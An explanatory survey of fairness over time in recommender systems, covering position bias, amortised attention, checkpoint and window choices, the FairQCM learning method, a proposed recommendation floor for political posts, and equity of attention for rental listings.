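# Fairness over time in recommender systems: constraints on the order and timing of recommendations

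## What fairness means in a recommender system, and what a single snapshot misses

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user, such as songs, products, news stories, rental flats or other people, from a catalogue too large to browse. Its picks also determine who gets seen, so fairness concerns both the people who receive the lists and the people whose work or goods appear in them. Researchers have mostly studied snapshot fairness, which judges one list or one set of lists produced at a single moment. Fairness over time concerns what a listener or a seller has received over a longer period, such as a month, and how the order and timing of the lists shaped it.

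### How a recommender works, and who can lose by it

A basic recommender system predicts how relevant each item is to a given user, sorts the items by that score, and shows the top of the list, usually one to twenty items (Rampisela, 2025, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*). The scores come from past behaviour. Some of it is explicit, such as a star rating, but most services infer what a person likes from clicks, plays and purchases. Users react to the new list, and the operator retrains the model on those reactions. Large services also gather a set of candidate items before scoring them. The social network X published the code of its main feed in January 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the system mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts that a machine-learning model finds elsewhere on the platform.

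Unfairness to users usually means that some people get better recommendations than others, as when a service finds good jobs for some and poor ones for others. Unfairness to providers (the sellers, hosts, artists or publishers behind the items) usually means that the system shows some providers' items more often or more prominently than others'. Fairness to both groups is usually, but not always, judged by equality. Rampisela, for example, cites the view that users who pay for a service should get better recommendations than those who don't.

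Fairness for both users and providers can be assessed between groups or between individuals. Group fairness requires that groups, such as women and men, fare similarly on average. Individual fairness requires that similar individuals be treated similarly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommendation*, point out that neither guarantees the other. Two groups can have the same average while some members do far better than others, and everyone within each group can fare alike while one group does worse than the other. Rampisela gives a hand-picked example with 912 users in two groups. The average quality of recommendations was 0.546 in one group and 0.471 in the other, out of a maximum of 1. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all shares are equal, was 0.037 between the groups but 0.446 across individual users, so an auditor who looked only at the groups would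 have judged the system fair.

### Exposure, position bias and merit

An item's exposure is how likely it is to be seen, or how much it is seen, because of its position in the lists shown. Exposure depends heavily on position bias, people's tendency to look mostly at the top of a list regardless of what is there. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the position bias of a position as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Researchers can measure that fraction with eye-tracking, or estimate it by swapping items between positions and seeing how clicks change. Without such data, they often assume that position *j* has the weight 1/log₂(1 + *j*), which gives the first position a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29.

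Merit is the quantity to which exposure should be proportional. In practice it is nearly always the item's estimated relevance, so that an item twice as relevant as another deserves twice the exposure. A single list can rarely deliver this. Take three job applicants whom 80%, 79% and 78% of employers would find relevant, and sort them by relevance:

| Applicant | Relevance | Share of exposure by merit | Share of exposure in the list |
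|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 33.8% | 46.9% |
| B | 0.79 | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| C | 0.78 | 32.9% | 23.5% |

Changing the order would not fix the mismatch, because the three positions would still have exposure weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.50. Whoever is ranked first always gets twice the exposure of whoever is ranked third.

The relevance scores come from an example in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* by Singh and Joachims (2018), which has three more applicants with scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The first three applicants are men and the last three are women. The men's average relevance is 0.03 higher than the women's, yet sorting by relevance places all the men above the women. Singh and Joachims report that the women receive 30% less exposure. Their formula, however, gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, which is 45% less.

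Conversely, if one item is highly relevant and the rest are almost worthless, every possible list gives the rest more exposure than they merit, because each item has to appear somewhere in the list.

Singh and Joachims get round the problem by drawing the order at random. The system holds a table of probabilities *P*, in which *P*ᵢⱼ is the chance that item *i* lands in place *j*. The expected exposure of item *i* is the sum of *P*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ over all places, where *v*ⱼ is the weight of place *j*. Both the expected exposure and the list's expected usefulness to the user are linear in *P*, so standard optimisation software can find the most useful probabilities that meet a given fairness condition. If A, B and C have equal chances of landing in every place, each has an expected exposure of 0.71. But any one employer still sees only one order, so exposure is equal only on average over many draws,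 which doesn't help an applicant whose prospects depend on a single list.

Merit itself is open to dispute. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small lead might come from 3% of employers being biased, but they don't address that problem. In *Fair ranking*, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) object to the other half of the ratio, exposure, because it is only a stand-in for what providers care about, such as sales or job offers. Customers who discriminate can withhold those from a provider however prominently the system shows that provider.

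### Three kinds of order

Recommendations have an order at three levels, which the literature does not always distinguish. The first is the order of positions within one list, where position bias occurs. The second is the order of items within one user's session, as when a listener skips a song and the service chooses the next one in response. The third is the order of lists over days and weeks, in which a provider can be near the top on Monday and absent until Friday. A rule that governs positions within a list does not constrain the other two levels.

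The phrase "sequential recommendation" belongs to the second level and names a prediction task, not a fairness idea. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the task as predicting the next item a user will choose, *x*ₜ₊₁, from the user's history up to time *t*, which is the items *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ in the order the user chose them. The order matters because it carries information about short-term intent and changing taste, as *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains. A model can do this task very well and still give nearly all the exposure to a handful of providers.

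"Sequential fairness" is another term without a consistent meaning. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, found that researchers use "sequential", "temporal", "dynamic" and "long-term" fairness interchangeably for different problems. Some of the early work concerned two-stage hiring, where the sequence is a shortlist followed by a final decision. Readers therefore have to check what quantity each study adds up and over what period.

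### When the snapshot and the longer record disagree

A recommender system can pass a fairness check at every snapshot while the gap between groups keeps growing. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, simulated a "people you may know" service with 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group whose members began with networks about 30% larger than the minority's. With no fairness rule, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure, and after 2,500 time steps its networks were about 60% larger. When the researchers required equal average exposure for both groups in each list, regardless of merit, the majority's share of exposure fell to 66.3%, close to its share of the population. The gap in network size still grew, but more slowly. Majority members asked for recommendations more often, and their suggestions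 more often led to a connection.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing exposure in the lists with the connections people end up making. The result also depends on the simulation's assumption that people with large networks use the service more and connect more readily. But where that assumption holds, equal exposure in each list will not close the gap.

The three applicants can also illustrate the reverse case. Suppose the system shows A, B, C in the first list, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third. Every list is lopsided, but if each draws the same attention, all three applicants end with a total of 2.13. Their merits are so close that these equal totals are very nearly proportional to merit. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives the general condition, that each item's cumulative attention be proportional to its cumulative relevance over a sequence of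 rankings. Researchers call this amortised fairness. Whether it holds depends on the window, which is the set of rankings included in the totals, and on the checkpoint, which is the moment at which the condition must hold. After two of the three lists, A has 1.50, B has 1.63 and C has only 1.13, so an auditor who checked then would report a disparity that the third list removes.

### The feedback loop

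The rotation assumes that merit stays fixed while the lists change, but in a working system merit changes too. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, define the feedback loop as a cycle in which the operator trains the recommender on people's choices and its output influences their next choices. An item that starts near the top collects clicks, which raise its estimated relevance and keep it near the top. Patro and colleagues call this a first-exposed advantage and warn that a small provider who misses early exposure may not survive to receive it later. The merit on which proportional exposure is based is therefore partly a record of past exposure. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) concludes that designers should treat fairness as a quantity that changes with the loop, and should deliberately show items for which the system's estimates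 are still uncertain.

A simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues shows how far the feedback loop can make a one-time measurement misleading. They studied diversity of consumption rather than fairness, but both are difficult to measure for the same reason. Using purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records of 366 Last.fm users, they ran eight kinds of recommender for 24 simulated months, retraining every month. They also varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. At the end of the simulation, heavier reliance on recommendations generally went with more varied individual consumption, clearly on Last.fm and only mildly on Amazon. Over the months, however, each person's consumption grew steadily more concentrated on a few favourites, in both datasets and at every fixed level of reliance.

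Consumption narrowed even when nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items already popular, either overall or with that user, which narrows consumption on its own. The evidence on concentration across the catalogue is more directly relevant to providers. With one of the eight recommenders on the Amazon data, the Gini index of total purchases per item was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. On Last.fm the differences were small.

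### Most measurement still covers a single round

Patro and colleagues observed in 2022 that most work on fair ranking considered either a single ranking or a simple sum over several. Rampisela's thesis closely examines more than 29 fairness measures, but it still mostly evaluates systems at a fixed point in time and leaves in-depth study of repeated rounds to future work.

Even a measure designed for a series of rankings can miss what happens over time when it is applied to a single round. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring fairness and relevance together, using four recommenders and three fairness-correcting methods on six datasets. Several of the measures it tests come from work on series of rankings, but it applies them all to one round. One of these, Inequity of Amortized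 Attention, averages, over all items, the gap between each item's exposure and its relevance, with both rescaled to 0–1. In a series, an item that gets too little exposure in one round can make up the loss in a later one. A single round contains many users' lists, so exposure can still even out somewhat between users, but not over time.

A single round of recommendations is suitable for comparing measures and for working with recorded data, which contain no reactions to lists that users never saw. But it doesn't show whether later rounds leave out the same items. Suppose a service with 100 users shows each of them ten items from a catalogue of 5,000. Each round has 1,000 places, so at least 4,000 items are left out. One of the simpler measures in the 2026 comparison counts how many different items appear, and Rampisela and colleagues adjust it so that the best result achievable with the available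 places scores a perfect 1. A round with 1,000 different items therefore scores 1. If the service shows the same 1,000 items to different users each week, every round scores 1 while the other 4,000 items never appear, even though five rounds would be enough to show every item once.

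## When fairness is checked: at the end, at intervals or at every step

Two people can end up with equal totals even though one waited much longer. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 80,000 vaccine doses shared by two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The other sends each country 10,000 doses a month for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, people in country B get none for the first two months.

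The same can happen on a platform that has 20,000 impressions a week to share between two creators. (Impressions count every showing of an item, including repeat showings to the same person.) In the block plan, creator A gets all 20,000 for two weeks and creator B gets them for the next two. In the even plan, each gets 10,000 every week. The running totals are as follows:

| End of week | Block plan: A | Block plan: B | Gap | Even plan: A and B | Gap |
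|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 each | 0 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 each | 0 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 each | 0 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 each | 0 |

### Status, aggregation and filter

Alamdari and colleagues describe fairness over time with three functions. The status function *U* takes the history of the first *t* steps, τₜ, and returns one number for each person affected. In the example, these numbers are cumulative impressions, so after week 2 of the block plan *U*(τ₂) = (40,000, 0). The aggregation function turns the numbers into a fairness score, where higher is fairer. Its form *W* scores a single moment, and *W*ₑₓ scores a series of moments together. The filter function *B* equals 1 at the steps where fairness is checked and 0 at all others.

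The framework leaves the choice of functions open. The status could be a creator's sales, for example, or impressions divided by relevance if exposure should follow merit. Here, *W* is the negative of the gap between the two creators, and *W*ₑₓ is the sum of the scores from all checkpoints.

Long-term fairness depends only on the status after the final step, *T*. Periodic fairness combines checks made every *p* steps, and anytime fairness is the special case in which *p* is 1. Bounded fairness uses whatever checkpoints the filter picks, such as every millionth dose of vaccine. The two plans score as follows:

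| Definition | Formula | Weeks checked | Block plan | Even plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | *W*(*U*(τ₄)) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic, every two weeks | *W*ₑₓ(*U*(τ₂), *U*(τ₄)) | 2 and 4 | −40,000 | 0 |
| Anytime | *W*ₑₓ(*U*(τ₁), *U*(τ₂), *U*(τ₃), *U*(τ₄)) | 1 to 4 | −80,000 | 0 |
| Bounded, after every 60,000 impressions | *W*ₑₓ(*U*(τ₃)) | 3 | −20,000 | 0 |

The block plan has a lower score under the anytime definition than under the periodic one because *W*ₑₓ is a sum over checks and the anytime definition has more of them, not because the plan is twice as unfair. If *W*ₑₓ took the average instead, both scores would be −20,000, and if it took the worst checkpoint, both would be −40,000. With steady traffic, the bounded rule amounts to a check every three weeks, but if traffic doubled, the checks would come twice as often. What the anytime definition can detect also depends on the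 length of a step. With weekly steps, no check can detect a gap that opens on Monday and closes by Saturday.

The anytime score does not show who was ahead, because it counts every gap against the plan, whichever creator the gap favours. Suppose the platform runs the block plan and then runs it in reverse, with B first and A second. The anytime score over the eight weeks is −160,000. Some people would say that the two halves cancel out, and Alamdari and colleagues offer a measure that fits this view. It subtracts the average total from a person's total at each step and adds up the differences, so time ahead offsets time behind. Creator A scores +40,000 over the first four weeks and −40,000 over the next four, so the overall unfairness to A is zero, as it is to B.

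### Why the system needs a memory

Suppose that at the start of week 3 the audience and the catalogue are just as they were in week 1. Under the block plan B is 40,000 impressions behind, while under the even plan nobody is. A system whose only input is the present state cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has no basis for favouring B only when B is behind. Fairness over time is usually non-Markovian, which means that it depends on the history and not only on the present state.

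Adding the relevant part of the history to the state solves this problem. When a rule concerns the gap between two creators, A and B, the state only has to include A's lead over B. If the rule is checked periodically, the state must also include the number of steps left until the next check.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough to keep track of the status if and only if two conditions hold. The status must have a finite number of possible values, and for each value a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) must be able to recognise the histories that lead to it. A running total without an upper limit doesn't meet these conditions, but they point out that in practice a system may not run long enough for this to matter.

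Kumar and Yeoh (2025) show in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* that a finite memory can still be far too large to learn with. Suppose a system records impressions in steps of 1,000, and a creator can get up to 20,000 a week. After a year, each creator's total can take about 1,040 values, which gives about 1.1 million combinations for two creators and about 10³⁰ for ten.

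Kumar and Yeoh tested the problem in a simulation where an allocator shared two items among ten people at each step. Two of the people always valued the items highly and so tended to win them. A learner with the full running totals did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a learner with no memory. Learners whose totals gradually faded kept inequality low even in the longest runs. Every learner had the same training budget of one million steps, which is only 100 of the longest runs.

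### How FairQCM learns

A system with a memory has more to learn, because the best choice in an otherwise identical situation now depends on the totals. Alamdari and colleagues designed FairQCM, short for Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories, to learn more from each trial. It builds on Q-learning, a standard method in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and keeps an estimate *Q*(*x*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *x*. In FairQCM the situation includes the memory, and the reward after each step is the fairness score *W*(*U*).

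Suppose A is 40,000 impressions ahead and the system gives the next 20,000 to B. A's lead falls to 20,000, and the reward is −20,000. Updating the memory takes only simple arithmetic, so the program can also calculate the result of the same action from other starting points. B would now lead by 20,000 if the creators had been level, or by 40,000 if B had already been 20,000 ahead. FairQCM learns from these imagined cases as well as the real one, moving *Q*(*x*, *a*) a little towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*x*′, *a*′) after each. Here *r* is the reward, *x*′ is the next situation, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and the maximum is over the possible next actions *a*′.

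The program picks the imagined memories before it observes the result of the action. Otherwise it might generate more of them after a lucky result and so overestimate how often such results occur. For the version that stores *Q* in a table, Alamdari and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the best possible ones if the program keeps trying every action in every situation and reduces its corrections at a suitable rate.

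The imagined cases are valid only if the world would have responded the same way whatever the memory contained. That assumption is reasonable for handing out doughnuts, the task Alamdari and colleagues used to test the method. It is less reasonable for a recommender, where 40,000 past impressions may have gained A followers who will click on A's next post. A would still have those followers in an imagined case with no past impressions, unless the system's description of the present already includes A's popularity.

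### What the experiments found

The main experiment simulates a shop that bakes one doughnut per step, for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The status is the number of doughnuts *U*ᵢ that each customer *i* has had. The reward is zero if the doughnut is wasted. Otherwise it is the sum of log(*U*ᵢ + 1) over the customers, which rises most when the doughnut goes to the customer who has had the fewest.

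The experiment compared FairQCM with learners that had other kinds of memory. One stored every customer's total, and another stored only how far each total exceeded the smallest. A third stored the totals but reset them to zero whenever all five were equal. A recurrent neural network had no explicit totals and had to learn what to retain from earlier steps. Over ten repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, FairQCM accumulated a higher fairness score than any of the others. The recurrent network learned sooner not to waste doughnuts and scored higher than some of the learners with explicit totals.

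The second experiment simulates a bank with four loan applicants in two groups. At the start, members of one group have a 50% chance of repaying and members of the other a 90% chance. The fairness score is the negative of the difference in the number of loans each group has received. The bank must also make a profit of 10%. All the methods met the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness score.

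FairQCM learned more from each real trial, but it also used more computation. In the doughnut shop simulation, it added up to 32 imagined cases to each real one and trained on batches of 2,048 cases, while the three learners with stored totals used batches of 64. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the larger batches. Both simulations are also far smaller than a recommender with thousands of creators.

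### Running totals, resetting windows and sliding windows

An operator who sets checkpoints for measuring fairness also has to choose how far back to count. In Alamdari and colleagues' main examples, each checkpoint covers everything since the start. An operator could instead count only what happened within a window. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) allows for this by defining fairness over the history between any two chosen times.

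A resetting window restarts from zero at fixed dates, like a monthly phone allowance. A sliding window always covers the most recent period, such as the last 14 days. The next table applies two-week windows of both kinds to the block plan. It shows A's lead over B, so a minus sign means B is ahead.

| End of week | Running total | Window that resets every two weeks | Sliding window of two weeks |
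|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | −20,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −40,000 | −40,000 |

At the end of week 3, A is ahead in the running total, B is ahead in the resetting window, and the two are level in the sliding window. At the end of week 4, B has a large lead in both windows, although it has only just caught up in the running total. An operator who corrects an earlier imbalance can therefore appear to be creating a new one.

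A running total carries every shortfall forward until the operator makes up for it, which causes trouble when people join late. Kumar and Yeoh give the example of Alice, who is alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. If A is alone on the platform for ten weeks and collects 200,000 impressions before B joins, a rule that equalises totals gives B every impression for the next ten weeks. Creators could exploit such a rule by abandoning a successful account and opening a new one with a total of zero.

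Operators can also exploit a long record if the measure is an average over time. Kumar and Yeoh show that after *t* steps, the latest step has a weight of 1/*t*. After 100 weeks, a week in which A gets everything hardly changes the average.

A resetting window discards any past imbalance at each boundary, and an operator can exploit the dates. Suppose A and B must receive equal impressions within each four-week window. In the first window, the platform shows B for two weeks and then A for two. In the second, it shows A first and then B. Both windows pass, but A receives all 80,000 impressions over four consecutive weeks. Resetting windows are nevertheless easy to administer, and Meta's legal settlement over housing advertisements also uses fixed periods, with a 30-day baseline and a four-month reporting period.

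Even when every period is fair, the whole may not be, if the rule compares rates instead of totals. This matters for fairness shields, programs that step in to correct decisions while a system is running. Earlier shields adopted Alamdari and colleagues' definition and enforced fairness at set intervals, according to *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026). The simplest way to build one is to reuse the same shield in each period, but *Fairness Shields* (2024) shows that this can fail. Suppose a platform promotes some of the posts that two groups of creators submit:

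| | Group 1: promoted / submitted | Group 2: promoted / submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 90 / 100 (90%) | 9 / 10 (90%) |
| Week 2 | 1 / 10 (10%) | 10 / 100 (10%) |
| Both weeks | 91 / 110 (83%) | 19 / 110 (17%) |

The groups have equal rates in each week, yet over both weeks they are about 65 percentage points apart. *Fairness Shields* proves that this cannot happen if the two groups appear equally often in every period. Another weakness is that such rules tolerate some bias. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that a bias can stay below the permitted limit at every check without shrinking towards zero.

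A sliding window has no boundary dates to exploit, but past imbalances stop counting once they fall outside it. If the platform gives creator A all the impressions for two weeks and then splits them evenly between A and B, a two-week window shows the creators as level by the end of week 4, even though B was never compensated. A sliding window also needs more storage than a running total, because the system must keep each day's count in order to subtract it when that day drops out. A 28-day window requires 28 daily counts for every creator.

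Fairness over a short window doesn't guarantee fairness in the long run. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated vaccination in two communities, measuring short-term fairness over a sliding window and long-term fairness by the difference in the communities' health. The method that scored best on short-term fairness did not score best on long-term fairness.

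Kumar and Yeoh's fading totals are a compromise. At every step, the system multiplies the old total by a number γ between 0 and 1 and adds what is new. With γ = 0.9, an impression loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps, and the total weight is the same as if the system counted the last ten steps equally. The total stays bounded however long the system runs, and the system stores only one number per person. In the late-arrival example, with weekly steps, B would get everything for five weeks instead of ten. But an operator can still wait for a debt to fade, and somebody has to choose γ, whose best value in Kumar and Yeoh's experiments depended on the measure of fairness.

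### A guaranteed minimum for political posts

*Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026) proposes a fairness rule with a resetting window for political speech on social media. Every verified account would be entitled to a "recommendation floor", a minimum number of recommendations per period. In Brown's illustration, the platform shows up to ten political posts per account per week at least 500 times each, so an account that posts all ten gets at least 5,000 impressions. The platform chooses viewers by interest and location, so a post in Japanese about bike lanes in Tokyo might go to people in Tokyo who are interested in local politics. Posts that break the platform's content rules don't qualify. Verification is meant to keep out bots and limit each person to one account.

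The argument starts from the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that democracy requires an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. That includes the vote and also informal influence, which depends on resources such as money and free time. Brown argues that reach, the ability to get a hearing, is another of these resources. A small audience may be enough for self-respect or friendship, but political speakers compete for the attention of the same citizens, so one side's huge audience weakens the other side's voice. Attention is also very concentrated. Brown cites research on Twitter in which the top 20% of users had more than 96% of followers and 93% of retweets.

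Some speakers may have few readers because their posts are dull, but a platform can't reliably tell them apart from people who lack time, money or know-how. Brown would give all of them the benefit of the doubt, arguing that showing some unwanted posts harms democracy less than leaving citizens unheard.

How much space the floor would take up depends on how many people use it. Suppose each user sees 100 recommended posts a day, or 700 a week. Every person who uses the full allowance needs 5,000 impressions, so the size of the platform cancels out and only the share of users who take part matters:

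| Share of users who use the full allowance | Guaranteed posts shown to each user per week | Share of all recommended posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 7% |
| 5% | 250 | 36% |
| 10% | 500 | 71% |
| 14% | 700 | 100% |

These figures overstate how much other content the floor would displace, since some of the posts would have reached 500 impressions anyway. Still, Brown wants the floor to encourage more people to take part, and the more people do, the harder the guarantee becomes to meet. A platform could lower the guarantee as participation grew. Brown accepts that the right numbers will vary between platforms and calls for simulations to find them.

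The burden on readers is a serious objection even at lower levels. Brown replies that users could still scroll past a post, block its author and follow whomever they liked, and that they have little say over what current algorithms recommend anyway. That answer is fair at seven guaranteed posts a day but weak at 71. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own proposal, a feed that mirrors the distribution of political views in the population. The paper suggests letting users choose a balance between that feed and the accounts they follow.

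Brown also considers the objections that platforms are private property and that floors could cost platforms and influencers money. Brown replies that large platforms now serve as town squares, and that democratic aims can justify limits on owners and markets, much as public health justifies warning labels on cigarettes.

If, as Brown assumes, political influence depends on one's share of attention, a floor of 5,000 impressions does little for someone whose opponent has 50 million. Brown acknowledges that floors would not achieve perfect equality and discusses, but does not defend, ceilings on the most visible posts. A ceiling could stop a video of police brutality from spreading, or keep citizens from seeing what their elected leaders say.

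Measuring the guarantee in impressions is also a problem, because impressions count showings rather than people. A platform could meet the guarantee by showing a post ten times to each of 50 users, or by placing it where few people look. A rule about being heard would work better if it counted the different people who saw the post and took its position into account.

Brown expects the limit on posts to discourage people from flooding the platform. It would do less to stop organised groups. A campaign that persuaded 1,000 supporters to post its messages could claim five million guaranteed impressions a week, using only genuine, verified accounts.

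The choice of window also affects who benefits. If the allowance resets on Monday, someone can publish ten posts on Sunday and ten more the next day, and so claim 10,000 impressions in two days. A sliding window of seven days would prevent that. A running balance would help people who rarely post but care about one local decision, because they could save up their allowance. But after 12 weeks without posting, an account would have 60,000 impressions saved, and many accounts might use theirs just before an election. Under any of these windows, a platform that only has to meet the floor by Sunday night could deliver the impressions too late for a Thursday vote, unless the rule added a checkpoint on Wednesday.

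## Attention shared out over many rankings: rental listings

Brown's floor would guarantee every account the same minimum. A rental site has reason to treat its listings differently, because guests like some flats better than others. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) worked out how such a site could achieve amortised fairness, which means sharing out attention fairly over many rankings. A listing's attention is the exposure it gets from its place in each ranking.

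### Proportional totals

Let *A*ᵢ be the total attention that listing *i* receives over a series of rankings, and *R*ᵢ its total relevance over the same rankings. The series has equity of amortised attention if the ratio *A*ᵢ/*R*ᵢ is the same for every listing.

Biega and colleagues rescale the numbers so that the relevance scores in each ranking add up to 1, and so do the attention weights of the places. A listing's relevance score is then the share of attention it deserves, and the condition becomes *A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ. Unfairness is the sum of the gaps:

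unfairness = Σᵢ |*A*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ|

Suppose listing A has a relevance of 0.52 and listing B 0.48, while the first place gets 0.6 of the attention and the second gets 0.4. If the site always puts A first, each ranking gives A 0.08 more attention than it deserves and B 0.08 less. Unfairness, the sum of these gaps, grows by 0.16 each time and reaches 1.6 after ten rankings.

The online version of the rule decides each ranking as the search comes in, knowing the past totals but not the future searches. It picks the order that leaves the least unfairness:

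| Ranking | First place | A's total attention minus its total relevance | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +0.08 | 0.16 |
| 2 | B | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | A | +0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | B | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 0 |

In the second ranking, for example, putting A first again would raise its lead to 0.16, while putting B first leaves A only 0.04 behind. After five rankings, A has been first three times and received 2.6 units of attention, exactly five times 0.52, and the cycle starts again.

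Checking one ranking at a time would favour the fixed order, because unfairness is 0.16 with A in first place and 0.24 with B in first place. Rampisela rescales a later version of the measure so that the fairest possible list for a user scores 0 and the least fair scores 1. The fairest list is the one sorted by relevance, so ten such lists would each score 0, even though B would have missed out on 0.8 units of attention in total.

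### The integer program and its quality floor

With thousands of listings, a site can't compare every possible order. Biega and colleagues therefore express the choice as an integer linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve. The variable *X*ᵢⱼ equals 1 if listing *i* takes place *j*, and 0 otherwise. The program minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ |*A*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ − (*R*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ)| · *X*ᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ are the totals before the current ranking, *w*ⱼ is the attention place *j* gets, and *r*ᵢ is the listing's relevance to the current search. The expression between the bars is the gap listing *i* would have after taking place *j*. The site can calculate these gaps beforehand, so the software only has to choose among them.

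Three of the constraints make the result a proper ranking. Each *X*ᵢⱼ must be 0 or 1, so no listing can take a fraction of a place. For each listing, the *X*ᵢⱼ must add up to 1 over all places, so the listing appears exactly once. For each place, the *X*ᵢⱼ must add up to 1 over all listings, so the place holds exactly one listing.

The last constraint limits how much ranking quality the person searching can lose. It uses a standard measure of quality, discounted cumulative gain, which adds up (2ʳ − 1)/log₂(*j* + 1) over the first *k* places, where *r* is the relevance of the listing in place *j*. The new ranking must score at least θ times as much as the ranking sorted by relevance. Any order is allowed when θ = 0, while θ = 1 allows only changes that don't lower the score, such as swapping two listings with equal relevance.

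In the two-listing example, putting B first keeps 97.9% of the quality if both places count, but only 91.0% if just the first place counts. A floor of 95% would therefore permit the cycle only if both places count. If just the first counts, A stays on top and unfairness again reaches 1.6 after ten rankings.

The program has one variable for every pair of a listing and a position in the ranking, or about 20.5 million variables for the 4,529 Hong Kong listings in the study. Biega and colleagues cut this to 10,000 by considering only 100 candidates for each ranking. They include the *k* most relevant listings, so that a solution always exists, and fill the rest of the 100 with the listings whose attention falls furthest short of their relevance.

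### The experiments

Biega and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial datasets of 100 items each. Relevance was equal for all items in one dataset, fell in equal steps with rank in another, and fell exponentially with rank in the third. They then used Airbnb listings from Boston (3,944 listings), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), with guests' review ratings as the relevance scores. One series repeated a ranking by overall rating 20,000 times. Another cycled 3,000 times through seven rankings, based on the overall rating and on ratings for qualities such as cleanliness, location and value.

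They used two models of attention. In the singular model, the first place gets all the attention, as on a service like Uber that offers a single match. In the geometric model, each place gets half as much as the one above it, and places below the fifth get none. The five places get about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3% of the total. The quality floor covered the first place in the singular model and the first five in the geometric one.

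Rotation does not reduce ranking quality when all items are equally relevant. Under the singular model, keeping 100 such items in a fixed order adds 1.98 to unfairness with every ranking. The online rule puts each item first once in every 100 rankings. By the formula, unfairness then rises to 50 halfway through the cycle and returns to zero at the end.

The quality floor matters more when relevance differs. When scores fell in equal steps, the program did better than the fixed order under the singular model only with floors below 0.8. When they fell exponentially, a floor of 0.5 or more prevented any change. Under the geometric model, though, the exponential data needed little correction because attention and relevance fell at almost the same rate.

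The Airbnb ratings were close together, with many ties at the top. Under the singular model, repeating the same ranking made unfairness grow steadily. Without a quality floor, the program prevented any lasting growth in unfairness, which came close to zero about once every *n* rankings, where *n* is the number of listings in the city. Boston has 3,944 listings, so if guests made 100 such searches a day, a full cycle would take about 39 days.

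The seven-rating series was easier to balance, because a listing that ranked low for location might rank high for cleanliness, and because more listings were tied for the top. Even θ = 1 worked very well for this series. In the Boston data, the loss of quality was often smaller than the floor allowed.

The shortlist of 100 candidates sometimes kept the program from limiting unfairness. When no underserved listing on it could take first place without breaching the quality floor, the program fell back on the most relevant listings, and unfairness grew as fast as under the fixed order. This could continue for thousands of rankings, until listings that were both relevant and underserved reached the shortlist.

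A further test used about 20,000 queries and the answers posted on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and ranked the people who wrote them. The method behaved much as before, but each person appeared in relatively few rankings, so balancing the totals took longer. Real rental searches may have the same problem, since a flat appears only when it suits the guest's dates and budget, whereas the Airbnb experiments ranked every listing in the city every time. Those experiments also calculated attention from the assumed models instead of observing guests, so they show that the method can balance the calculated totals, but not that hosts would get more bookings.

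### Newcomers, duplicates and large hosts

The method avoids the late-arrival problem that running totals can cause. A new listing starts with no attention and no accumulated relevance, so its gap is zero and it is owed no attention for the time before it joined. It enters the queue between the listings that have had too much attention and those that have had too little.

But a host could still erase a surplus by deleting a listing and posting it again, or claim more attention by posting a duplicate. If A's host in the two-listing example posted a second copy of the flat, the three relevance scores would rescale to 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, and the host's deserved share would rise from 52% to 68%.

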